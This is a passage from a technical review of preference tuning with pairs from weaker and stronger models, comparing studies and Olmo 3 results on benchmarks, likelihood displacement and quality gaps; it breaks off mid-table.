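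The student trained on GPT-4o's labels also did worse on AlpacaEval 2. Geng and colleagues attribute this to judges' preference for long answers. That student's answers were about 200 characters longer, and the benchmark corrects for length. The size heuristic has no built-in preference for length. In all three weak datasets, the chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens versus 777 for the best pair, and 777 versus 1,318 for the weakest), probably because very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. So the gains probably don't come from a preference for longer answers, though avoiding repetitive text may explain part of them.

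The recipe also worked on a different student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT. Preference pairs from the 3B and 1.5B Qwen models raised its average from 50.0 to 55.0, while OLMo's own preference dataset, built with strong models, raised it to 54.8. This is good evidence that the recipe carries over to other students, but weaker evidence that students can exceed their data, because the 3B generator's average of 57.5 was higher than the student's both before and after training. The student did overtake the generator on GSM8K, where its score rose from 73.5% to 80.6%.

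Tülu-3-8B-SFT averaged 62.4 when trained with SimPO, a preference loss that needs no reference model, instead of DPO. That is one point below the DPO result but 5.2 points above the starting model. AlpacaEval 2 again accounts for most of the difference between the two losses.

### Safety outside the main average

None of the eleven benchmarks measures safety, so two students with the same average score can differ in how safe they are. Geng and colleagues ran six more tests. Three measure how a model handles unsafe requests, and three measure how well it resists jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training. Higher scores are better.

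| Preference data | Unsafe requests | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 95.6 | 79.1 |

Scores on unsafe requests barely changed, but jailbreak resistance fell with every dataset. It fell most with the 3B Qwen pairs, which gave the best general scores. One possible explanation is that the 3B Qwen model is less resistant to jailbreaks than the 1.5B model (57.6 versus 71.1), so preferring the larger model's responses could teach the student to be easier to manipulate.

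The Llama results don't fit this explanation. Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B (80.5 vs. 74.4), but the student trained to prefer the 3B model's responses lost eight points. Geng and colleagues suspect the cause is the prompts, which are the same in all four datasets. If few of the prompts bring out a difference in safety, the student can't learn safety from the pairs, and training may weaken what it learned earlier. They didn't test this by changing the prompts.

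### Adoption in SmolLM3 and Olmo 3

Developers of two open model families adopted similar data in 2025. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes the training of SmolLM3, a 3B-parameter multilingual reasoning model. The launch post for Olmo 3, also titled *Olmo 3*, says both projects took a very similar approach, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. According to the post, the two Qwen3 models differ very consistently, and the gains were much larger than expected.

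The *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) reports that preference tuning raised SmolLM3's scores on instruction-following tests such as IFEval by 15 to 20 points over SFT. The developers used anchored preference optimization, a relative of DPO. The gain is measured against SFT alone, so it doesn't show how much the choice of generators contributed.

*Olmo 3* compares imitation with preference tuning and reports the scores by task. The developers prepared 200,000 prompts for Olmo 3 Think, the model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, and ran the comparison on an early 7B version. In the table, LiveCodeBench and HumanEval+ test coding.

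| | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | Student before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 80.3 | 11.2 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.0 | 15.2 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 89.6 | 34.4 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| HumanEval+ | 90.9 | 14.8 | 88.1 | 83.4 | 91.5 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 88.8 | 55.8 | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| IFEval | 87.4 | 62.3 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Average of 10 tests | 83.2 | 35.1 | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

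Imitation lowered all ten scores, including those not shown, while DPO raised seven. The experiment therefore shows that training on a contrast between responses can help where imitating the same responses fails. But it doesn't show a student overtaking its source, because Qwen3 32B led the student on all ten tests before training and on nine afterward.

The IFEval result suggests that a gap in the generators' overall ability, or even in the tested skill, doesn't guarantee that their responses to the training prompts show that skill. Qwen3 32B scores 25 points higher than Qwen3 0.6B on IFEval, but learning to prefer the larger model's responses lowered the student's score by 4.5 points, more than imitation did. Random variation in testing is an unlikely cause, because IFEval scores typically varied by only 0.9 points when the developers evaluated 14 models three times each. The final 7B and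 32B Think models also lost points on IFEval at this stage, so the effect is not specific to one run.

The 32B student was the same size as Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses. Preference tuning raised the student's scores by about two points on average across the 17 that *Olmo 3* reports. The student led Qwen3 32B on two of them before tuning and on four after. On PopQA, which asks for facts about little-known subjects, its score rose from 33.1 to 37.0, compared with 30.7 for Qwen3 32B. The delta learning hypothesis predicts this kind of gain, although longer answers may explain part of it.

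### Reinforcement learning after preference tuning

Preference tuning is the middle stage of the Olmo 3 recipe. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes its own answers and a program checks them, for instance by comparing a maths answer with the known solution. Olmo 3 also uses a judge model in this stage to score open-ended chat.

The developers tested whether preference tuning still helps when reinforcement learning follows it. They ran 1,000 steps on the 7B model twice, starting once from the SFT model and once from the DPO model.

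| Stages | Average of 10 tests |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

Most of the benefit of DPO remained after reinforcement learning, which added 1.8 points to the SFT model and 1.4 to the DPO model. The gap between them narrowed only from 2.6 points to 2.2. Reinforcement learning also reversed the earlier drop on IFEval, where both models finished between 82 and 83. The DPO model lost a little of its earlier gain on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench.

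Each figure comes from a single training run. The repeated evaluations suggest that an average over these ten tests would vary by only about 0.2 points between evaluations, but they don't measure variation between training runs. A longer run from the SFT model might also catch up. In a separate experiment at 32B, reinforcement learning was still improving the model after 2,300 steps.

Another result bears on whether the student gained ability or only became more consistent. *Olmo 3* reports how many AIME problems each 7B model solves at least once in up to 32 attempts. If preference tuning only made occasional correct answers more frequent, the SFT model should catch up as the number of attempts grows, but the DPO model was still ahead at 32. The developers conclude that contrastive training extends what the model can solve. The result supports that view, but the SFT model might still be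 able to solve the same problems at rates too low to show up in 32 attempts.

### Combining size-ordered and judged pairs

Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, without long reasoning. Its developers first tried to modernize the judge-based pipeline by replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-4.1 and using a newer pool of models to generate responses. The resulting data did no better than the preference data from their previous model, OLMo 2.

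They suspected that the chosen and rejected responses differed little because nearly every model in the new pool was good. They therefore made the rejected responses worse, first by including weak models in every comparison and then by always rejecting the lowest-scoring response. The table gives averages over nine tests for a 7B development model.

| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
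| OLMo 2 preference data | 55.5 |
| GPT-4.1 judge and newer response models | 55.4 |
| GPT-4.1 judge, with weak models in every comparison | 56.3 |
| GPT-4.1 judge, with weak models and the worst response rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, with no judge | 57.6 |
| Size-ordered and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

Making the rejected responses worse raised the average by two points, without any attempt to improve the chosen ones. The size-ordered pairs, which needed no judge, did as well as the best of the judged data.

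Combining size-ordered pairs with judged pairs beat using either alone, which suggests that a strong judge still adds something. Size-ordered pairs did better on MATH, 79.1 to 72.6, and judged pairs did better on IFEval, 82.3 to 78.6. A benefit from judging doesn't contradict the earlier test in which GPT-4o's labels brought no improvement, because the judge in that test only relabeled responses from two fixed models, while the judged pairs in Olmo 3 also contain responses from many other models.

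However, much of the gain from combining the data comes from the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. Training on the combined data gave a score of 66.9 there, compared with 49.5 for size-ordered pairs and 53.6 for judged ones. Without that benchmark, the combined data's lead over size-ordered pairs alone shrinks from 2.8 points to about one.

The 32B Instruct student overtook Qwen3 32B on many tests. Qwen3 32B scores 27.9 on AIME 2024 with its reasoning mode off, as it was when it wrote the chosen responses. Preference tuning raised the student's score from 12.7 to 35.2. Across the 20 scores that *Olmo 3* reports for this version, the student led Qwen3 32B on four before preference tuning and on twelve afterward.

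These are the most striking results in the Olmo 3 tables, but they come from the full training mix, in which judged pairs also supply chosen responses from other models. The student also had an advantage because the developers built the Instruct models on the Think models' SFT stage, after which the 32B Think model scored 73.5 on AIME 2024. Preference tuning may have recovered some of the mathematical ability that the Instruct model no longer showed once it had learned to answer briefly. Longer answers may also have helped, since the developers note that AIME and MATH scores rise with response length.

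### Lessons from running the method at scale

Unlike the small Qwen 2.5 models, Qwen3 32B tends to write longer responses than its smaller partner. In a fifth of the size-ordered pairs for the Instruct model, the chosen response was more than 560 tokens longer than the rejected one. Training on such pairs makes the student wordy, so for chat prompts the developers kept only pairs in which the two responses differed by at most 100 tokens in length.

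This filter lowered scores on mathematics, but the developers preferred the shorter answers when they tried the models themselves. During later reinforcement learning, the 7B model could use only about 8,000 tokens per answer, and the more concise model ended up with better scores. The developers suggest it made better use of the limited space.

In their July 2026 talk, Geng and Lambert said their models scored better on tests of hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact, but seemed to hallucinate more in conversation. They traced this to the length bias. A longer answer is more likely to include the expected fact, but it also has more room for false statements. PopQA scores in Olmo 3 fit this account. The test checks whether the response contains the right answer, and scores rose by about four points with preference tuning at both sizes of the Think model. After reinforcement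 learning, the 32B model's score fell below its starting level.

Another problem discussed in the talk was that models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. The Olmo 3 developers removed chosen responses that made such claims but left the rejected responses unfiltered. If a false identity appears only in rejected responses, DPO should make the student less likely to repeat it. Filtering both sides would remove these claims without teaching the student to avoid them.

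The effect of prompt choice was hard to predict. Adding more coding prompts lowered coding scores, and *Olmo 3* reports that the prompts' topics often did not match the skills that improved. A coding prompt helps only if the two responses differ in a way that is useful for coding. The developers eventually tested nine hand-made mixtures of prompts and kept the best.

A model's score after one training stage may not predict how well it does after the next. Geng and Lambert describe an SFT model that scored lower than another but was much better after DPO. A team that kept only the best model at each stage would have discarded it. Similarly, the length filter lowered scores after DPO but raised them after reinforcement learning. Academic experiments usually study preference tuning alone, so these interactions don't appear. Large runs also fail for reasons unrelated to the data. One problem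 visible in the training loss went away only after changes to how the processors communicated and divided up the model.

The amount of training also needed close control. With size-ordered pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles peaked at about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then leveled off or fell, while AIME 2024 scores were still rising. In the logistic proof, too much training also does harm, but the limit can be calculated. The Olmo 3 developers had to find theirs by training on different amounts of data and comparing benchmark scores. Weak pairs remove the need for a stronger model to write or rank the training responses, but deciding when to stop training still requires tests that someone can score.

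## The size of the gap and the quality of the preferred response

The Olmo 3 developers gained two points by making rejected responses worse, without trying to improve the chosen ones. A smaller model can always write worse responses, but better ones may not exist when the student is already the most capable model available. It therefore matters how much of DPO's benefit comes from the quality gap and how much from the chosen responses themselves, and the studies that have measured this seem to disagree.

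### Twenty-one pairs of Qwen models

The Qwen 2.5 Instruct family has seven sizes, from 0.5B to 72B, which makes 21 pairs of a larger and a smaller model. Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each pair, using the same 100,000 Tülu 3 prompts and always marking the larger model's response as chosen. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each dataset with length-normalised DPO. To measure the quality gap between the models in each pair, they had GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5.

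The student's average score over eleven benchmarks rose as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fit the same curve, although 22 models wrote its responses and a judge chose between them.

A gap of 0.55 is modest. It would result if a judge scored the chosen response one point higher in 70% of pairs, one point lower in 15%, and the same in the rest. The gain guaranteed by the logistic proof keeps growing with the gap, so the proof doesn't predict a plateau. Geng and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and attribute it to the greater complexity of language models.

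Three of the 21 datasets departed from the curve. One of them, which preferred the 1.5B model's responses to the 0.5B model's, improved the student by less than expected from the gap. Geng and colleagues suspect that the chosen responses were too weak, since the 1.5B model averages 45.8 on the benchmarks and the student starts at 57.2. But only this dataset had chosen responses from the 1.5B model, so the cause could also be something else about the pair.

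The other two exceptions are more surprising. Training the student to prefer the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or the 14B model left it worse than before. The four datasets that paired the 72B responses with those of even smaller models all improved it. The chosen responses were the same in all six datasets, so the choice of rejected responses determined whether training helped or hurt.

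The design can't fully separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the rejected responses' quality. Seven average scores determine all 21 gaps, so whenever the gap is large, a weak model wrote the rejected response. Some of the benefit might therefore come from learning to avoid the repetitive text of very small models. Each result is also the best of six combinations of learning rate and $\beta$, which adds some noise to the curve.

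### Source strength in imitation and preference tuning

Geng and colleagues also grouped the 21 datasets by the model that wrote the chosen responses and kept the best result in each group. For comparison, they fine-tuned the student directly on each model's responses.

SFT helped only when the source was stronger than the student, and stronger sources gave larger gains. DPO helped with every source. Its gain was smallest with the 1.5B model and larger with the 3B model, whose average of 57.5 roughly matches the student's. Sources stronger than the 3B model increased the gain only slightly.

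Keeping the best result from each group favours the stronger sources, because the 72B group contains six datasets and the 3B group only two. Results still rose only slightly with stronger sources, which makes the flattening more convincing. The same selection weakens the evidence about the 1.5B model, whose group contains a single dataset.

DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model gave a larger gain than SFT on responses from the 72B model. Geng and colleagues note that the student had already been trained with SFT on strong responses, so it may have had less to gain from further imitation. The result therefore doesn't show that preference tuning generally beats imitating a strong model.

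### How both responses can lose probability

While the student trained on the two harmful datasets, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell. DPO's loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between their log-ratios. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the chosen responses drops while the loss falls. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to responses as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

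The effect can arise from a single prompt with one-word responses. Before choosing the next token, a language model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers, $h$. Each token $z$ in its vocabulary has its own list, $W_z$, and the token's logit is $\langle W_z, h\rangle$. If training changes only $h$, a DPO step moves it in the direction $W_c - W_r$, the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's. The logit of every token then changes in proportion to

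$$\langle W_z,\; W_c - W_r\rangle.$$

Suppose "No" is the preferred response in the training pair and "Never" is the rejected one. The lists for "No", "Never" and "Yes" differ only in one number, which measures agreement. It is −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". The direction of training is −1 − (−2) = +1, toward agreement. A step of size 1 therefore raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2. The starting probabilities below are invented.

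| Token | Before training | After a step of 1 | After a step of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5.0% | 30.2% | 76.9% |
| No (chosen) | 80.0% | 65.3% | 22.5% |
| Never (rejected) | 15.0% | 4.5% | 0.6% |

The student has learned to be less negative, and its most likely answer is now the opposite of the chosen one. Training is still succeeding by DPO's measure, because "No" went from about 5 times as probable as "Never" to 39 times as probable.

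Razin and colleagues found this in real models, which they trained on single prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes".

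For longer responses, the effect depends on how similar the model's internal summaries of the two responses are. Let $H_c$ and $H_r$ be the sums of $h$ over all token positions in the chosen and rejected responses. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score,

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2,$$

which is high when pushing down the rejected response also pulls down the chosen one. To test it, they ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher the group's score, the more the chosen responses lost probability, and in the lowest-scoring groups they gained. Counting how many edits would turn one response into the other did not predict the effect.

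Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe requests, then trained it to prefer refusals. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. After training, the model's refusal rate on these requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs that scored lowest on a length-adjusted version of the measure prevented this drop.

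### Why pairs of strong responses might do harm

Razin and colleagues think that displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, where DPO usually improves models. Geng and colleagues suggest that displacement is more harmful when both responses are much better than the student's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

The same shift can help or hurt, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 10% of a student's answers resemble the chosen responses, 10% resemble the rejected ones, and the other 80% are its usual answers, which have a quality of 4.0. Training reduces the first two shares to 6% and 2%, so the share of usual answers rises to 92%.

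| Pair | Quality of chosen and rejected | Student's average before | Student's average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weaker than the student | 3.4 and 2.8 | 3.82 | 3.94 |
| Both stronger than the student | 4.6 and 4.4 | 4.10 | 4.04 |
| One stronger, one weaker | 4.6 and 2.8 | 3.94 | 4.01 |

When both responses lose probability, the student's average quality improves if both are weak, but the student gives up some of its best answers if both are strong. The third row fits the datasets in which 72B responses did help, since giving up some strong answers is worthwhile if the rejected response is poor enough. The example assumes that the lost probability goes to the student's usual answers, but the "No" and "Never" case shows that it may go to worse ones.

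This can't be the whole explanation. Preferring the 32B model to the 14B model did not hurt the student, although both models are also much stronger than the student. Geng and colleagues don't report whether probabilities also fell on the datasets that helped, so it's unclear whether displacement distinguishes the harmful ones. Wrong labels may also be a cause, since the size heuristic is probably less reliable for two strong models of similar quality.

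### Evidence that the chosen response matters most

Pan and colleagues reached a different conclusion with the same student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. For each prompt, they collected five responses from several sources and had a reward model rank them as best, high, medium, low or worst. They then varied one response in the pair at a time. The table shows their results for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs. The last column averages scores on AlpacaEval 2 and tests of knowledge, maths, instruction-following and truthfulness.

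| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of 5 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 59.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 60.2 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 62.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 64.3 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 62.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 62.8 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 62.0 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best quality added 4.4 points to the average. Pan and colleagues see no consistent trend when only the rejected response changes. That is true of their smaller dataset, 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, where the four averages are within half a point of one another. But on UltraFeedback, lowering the rejected response from high to worst quality added 2.3 points, about half as much as improving the chosen response.

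The first comparison also changes two things at once, because improving the chosen response widens the gap if the rejected response stays the same. Pan and colleagues addressed this with six more datasets that vary the gap and the quality of the chosen responses separately. Both are measured on the reward model's scale, where these responses have negative scores and higher is better.

| Average score of chosen responses | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
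|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

AlpacaEval scores were always higher when the chosen responses were better. With a gap of about 3.5, raising the chosen score from −5.15 to −2.98 added 8.7 points. With the chosen responses held fixed, a wider gap added only 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other, even though the gap more than tripled in the second case.

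These results are good evidence that, within this range, the quality of the chosen response matters more than the size of the gap. They don't show that the chosen responses must be better than the student's. The student more than doubled its AlpacaEval score by learning to prefer low-ranked responses to the worst ones. This may be delta learning, but the five responses were ranked only against one another, not against the student's own answers.

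### When preference tuning turns into imitation

Pan and colleagues also prove a result about a variant of DPO in which the student itself writes new rejected responses throughout training. For any model, the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

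If every sample gets the same weight, pushing down the student's own samples therefore has no effect on average. DPO's weights are all close to one half when $\beta$ is small and the margins stay near zero. The remaining gradient consists of the upward push on the chosen responses, which is the SFT gradient, and a term that keeps the student near the reference model.

In the experiments, this version of DPO and plain SFT on the best responses had average scores within a point of each other (62.4 and 61.6 on UltraFeedback). The student improved by imitating these responses because they were better than its own. The theorem suggests that the same procedure would make the student worse if the chosen responses were weak, bringing it down to their level. Delta learning avoids this because another model writes the rejected responses.

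A smaller amount of the student's own text can still be useful. Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% of pairs in which the student wrote the rejected response. The AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were the best ones, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were low-ranked.

### The argument for smaller gaps

*Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) gives a reason to prefer smaller gaps. As the student learns to order a pair correctly, its margin grows and DPO gives that pair less weight. If one response is obviously bad, the student should reach a large margin quickly, and the pair will then have almost no effect on training. A better rejected response should keep the pair informative for longer.

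This argument describes how soon a pair stops contributing, not how much the student learns from it in total. Every pair starts with a margin of zero and full weight, however large its quality gap. The argument could help explain why Geng and colleagues' curve levels off, since widening an already obvious gap would add little. It doesn't imply that a wide gap makes the student worse.

The weights may also fall more slowly than the argument suggests. Lee and colleagues trained their DPO models with $\beta = 0.01$, so the two log-ratios must differ by almost 300 before a pair's weight drops below 0.05. For a 300-token response, that is a difference of about one unit per token.

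Their experiments changed the prompts instead of the gap. The students, versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, wrote two responses to each of 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and a reward model scored them. If either score was too low, GPT-4o revised the prompt to make it clearer and more complete, and the student answered again. On AlpacaEval 2, the revised prompts raised the Llama student's score after DPO from 11.9 to 18.8, and the Mistral student's from 13.0 to 14.6.

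Clearer prompts improved the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones, so these gains don't isolate the effect of the gap. A preliminary test on 1,500 prompts suggests that the gap changed little. Among sixteen responses to each prompt, the best scored 0.128 on average for poor prompts and 0.150 for good ones, while the worst scored 0.063 and 0.092. The gap therefore shrank only from 0.065 to 0.058. Better chosen responses may account for the whole improvement.

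Another of their results suggests that the contrast can become too weak. With SimPO, scores fell when the revision was too aggressive. Lee and colleagues think this was probably because the responses became less varied, which weakened the preference signal.

### Whether the findings conflict

The three studies measured different things.

| | Students | Source of the responses | Measure of quality | Main outcome |
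|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Two Qwen 2.5 models per dataset | GPT-4o scores from 1 to 5 | Average of 11 benchmarks |
| Pan and colleagues | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Several sources, ranked for each prompt | Reward-model score | AlpacaEval 2 and four other benchmarks |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | The student | Reward-model score | Three benchmarks scored by judge models |

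The two studies' findings about the gap may differ mostly because they tested different ranges. If the reward model's scores behave like Bradley–Terry rewards, Pan and colleagues' smallest gap, 1.34, implies that the chosen response would win about 79% of comparisons, and their largest implies about 99%. In Geng and colleagues' pairs of 3B and 1.5B responses, whose gap exceeds 0.55, GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response 80.5% of the time. Even Pan and colleagues' smallest gap may therefore lie on the plateau that Geng and colleagues found, where widening the gap would have little effect. The conversion from gap to win rate is rough because it treats every pair as having the average gap.

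The disagreement about the quality of the chosen responses is harder to resolve. Geng and colleagues found little benefit from improving these responses once they matched the student's level. But Pan and colleagues' best responses were above that level, since imitating them helped, and choosing them still gave clearly better results than choosing lower-ranked ones.

The choice of benchmark explains part of the difference. AlpacaEval 2 counts for one eleventh of Geng and colleagues' average but is the main outcome for Pan and colleagues. When AlpacaEval 2 is excluded, the benefit of raising the chosen response from low to best on UltraFeedback falls from 4.4 points to 2.9. A reward model and the AlpacaEval judge may also give higher scores to the same stylistic features, in which case selecting responses for those features would raise the score more than choosing a stronger generator does.

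Even on AlpacaEval, better chosen responses don't always lead to a higher score. The chosen responses in the original Tülu 3 data were better than those in the 3B Qwen pairs, yet the student scored 32.8 after training on the Tülu 3 data and 36.1 after training on the Qwen pairs. The score of 36.1 is almost the same as Pan and colleagues' best result, 36.5, although the prompts and the number of pairs differed. The consistent contrast between two related models may make up for weaker chosen responses, but neither study tested this directly.

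### Conditions for a useful pair

For students of about 8B parameters, the case for weak pairs is clearest when the chosen responses roughly match the student's level and a judge such as GPT-4o rates them at least half a point above the rejected ones. Making the rejected responses even worse will probably add little. Chosen responses far below the student's level can still help, but the gain is likely to be smaller.

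If better chosen responses are available at the same gap, the evidence favours using them, especially when the goal is open-ended answers that a judge will rate. It is then safer to take the rejected responses from a weaker model, because pairing two strong models of similar quality is risky. If only the strong responses are available, SFT on them is an alternative, though it lowered the Olmo 3 student's scores.

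The half-point threshold comes from one judge, one family of generators and one student, so it may not transfer to others. Developers can check a pair of generators by training on a small sample and tracking both the benchmark scores and the probability the student assigns to the chosen responses. A fall in that probability is a reason to look at what the student now writes instead, though it does not prove harm.

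An average gap also hides what the two responses differ in, as the Olmo 3 student's losses on IFEval showed.

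## What a useful quality gap consists of

A chosen response may be better because its final answer is right, its reasoning is sound, or its format is cleaner, and a student can learn any of these differences. Correctness is the easiest to test because researchers can use problems with known answers to build some pairs that differ in correctness and others that don't.

### Preferring the less wrong answer

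*Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding et al., 2024) trained a student on wrong answers only. It used four tasks in which one wrong answer can be measurably closer to the truth than another. One task was to find the length of the shortest route through a network. If the correct length is 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than an answer of 11. The other tasks were a knowledge puzzle with three blanks, scored by the number of correct blanks; short biographies, scored by the share of facts that Wikipedia supports; and multiple-choice questions about common sense, scored by another model's rating of how plausible the answer is.

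Yao and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answer every question ten times. They discarded the correct answers, paired the wrong ones, and tried several ways to pick the less wrong answer in each pair without looking at the solution.

| How the less wrong answer was picked | Agreement with the measured order |
|---|---|
| Longer answer | 47–49% |
| GPT-4o compares the two answers | 56% |
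| The same, keeping only verdicts that survive swapping the answers | 62% |
| GPT-4o scores each answer, keeping the half of pairs with the widest score gaps | 64% |
| The same, keeping only the widest tenth | 71% |

Even the best method was only moderately accurate, since guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o was especially inaccurate at ranking its own mistakes. On the knowledge puzzle, its widest-gap scores correctly ordered 79% of Llama's pairs but only 40% of its own.

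Yao and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on sets of 4,000 wrong-answer pairs. They used four orderings, including the measured order, and two sources of answers (Llama alone or all three models). The table averages results across the eight students. Closeness ranges from 0 to 1 and is measured only on the answers that were still wrong.

| Task | Correct before | Correct after | Closeness before | Closeness after |
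|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge puzzle | 55.5% | 58.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Biographies | 2.7% | 8.0% | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Common sense | 66.9% | 68.3% | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Shortest route | 14.2% | 22.5% | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The share of correct answers rose by 4.5 points on average, and it rose in 30 of the 32 combinations of student and task. No response in the training data was correct, so the students can't have gained by copying correct solutions. Their confidence also became a slightly better guide to whether they were right.

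The evidence is limited because the test sets held about 60 questions or fewer, and the main results include no run with random or reversed labels to rule out other effects of training. The gain in correct answers also hardly carried over to related tasks. Accuracy rose by an average of only 0.2 points on a second set of common-sense questions and a second kind of network problem.

More accurate labels did not bring larger gains. The measured order, which is correct by definition, raised the share of correct answers by 4.1 points with Llama's own answers and 4.9 points with all three models' answers. GPT-4o's widest-gap pairs, with 71% of labels correct, raised it by 6.0 and 7.0 points. Most of this advantage came from the route problems. GPT-4o's pairs probably did better partly because the score filter keeps only pairs with an obvious difference, while the measured order also includes pairs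 that barely differ.

When correct answers were available, pairing them with wrong ones usually helped more than pairing wrong answers with each other. On the knowledge puzzle, training Llama to prefer its own right answers to its wrong ones raised accuracy to 80.5%, compared with 62.7% for the best set of wrong-answer pairs. On the route problems, however, right-over-wrong pairs from Llama's own answers brought accuracy only to 15.3%, while widest-gap pairs of wrong answers brought it to 29.2%. Llama rarely solves these problems, and it can supply right-over-wrong pairs only for the ones it sometimes solves, while pairs of wrong answers can also come from the harder ones.

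### Gaps between models and gaps within pairs

In these experiments, a judge or a measurement ordered every pair. With the size heuristic, developers know only that one generator is better on average. Individual pairs vary, so the smaller model may make an arithmetic error in one and give the better answer in the next. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the generator-level gap, the difference in ability between the two models, from the sample-level gap, the difference between the two responses in one pair.

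The student was Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model that averages 71.1% on seven maths tests. The first experiment tested whether weak pairs work for this kind of model, using 16,500 maths problems with chosen responses from s1-7B and rejected ones from s1-3B. On AIME 2024, s1-7B solves 18.5% of the problems and the student solves 61.0%. Training the student to imitate the s1-7B responses made it worse. DPO on the weak pairs improved it about as much as DPO on pairs of verified correct and incorrect answers from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model.

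The next experiment kept s1-3B as the source of rejected responses and strengthened the source of chosen ones in six steps, up to Nemotron-49B. Maths scores hardly changed from step to step. Scores on coding and on STEM tests, which cover science and engineering, rose steadily, although all the training problems were in maths.

To see what changed within the pairs, Lee, Zhou and colleagues had a judge, GPT-OSS-120b, rate each response from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

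- **Factuality:** the response uses the values and conditions given in the problem.
- **Strategy coherence:** the overall plan suits the problem.
- **Step coherence:** each step follows from the one before.
- **Computational precision:** the arithmetic and algebra are correct.
- **Signal-to-noise:** the response avoids repetition and digressions.

As the chosen model improved, the average gap widened on all five. For step coherence it grew from 0.96 with s1-7B to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B. Lee, Zhou and colleagues credit the gains outside maths to these wider gaps.

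Another explanation is possible because the source of rejected responses never changed, so a wider gap always came with better chosen responses. The strongest generator, Nemotron-49B, was also much further ahead of the student outside maths. It scores 27.7 on LiveCodeBench, against the student's 12.1, and 77.0 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of expert knowledge, against 57.7, but it leads by only about three points on the seven maths tests. The same pattern would appear if students gained more where their source was further ahead. The step-coherence gap also barely grew over the last three generators (2.01, 2.00 and 2.08), so it can't explain much of any improvement among them.

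### Preferring wrong answers to right ones

In another experiment, Lee, Zhou and colleagues used one generator, Nemotron-4B, for all the responses to 3,500 maths problems. They built four datasets that covered every combination of right and wrong answers. The student was again Nemotron-8B.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Maths | STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 73.0 | 57.3 |
| Right | Right | 71.9–73.0 | 56.7 |
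| Wrong | Right | 71.9–73.0 | 56.6 |
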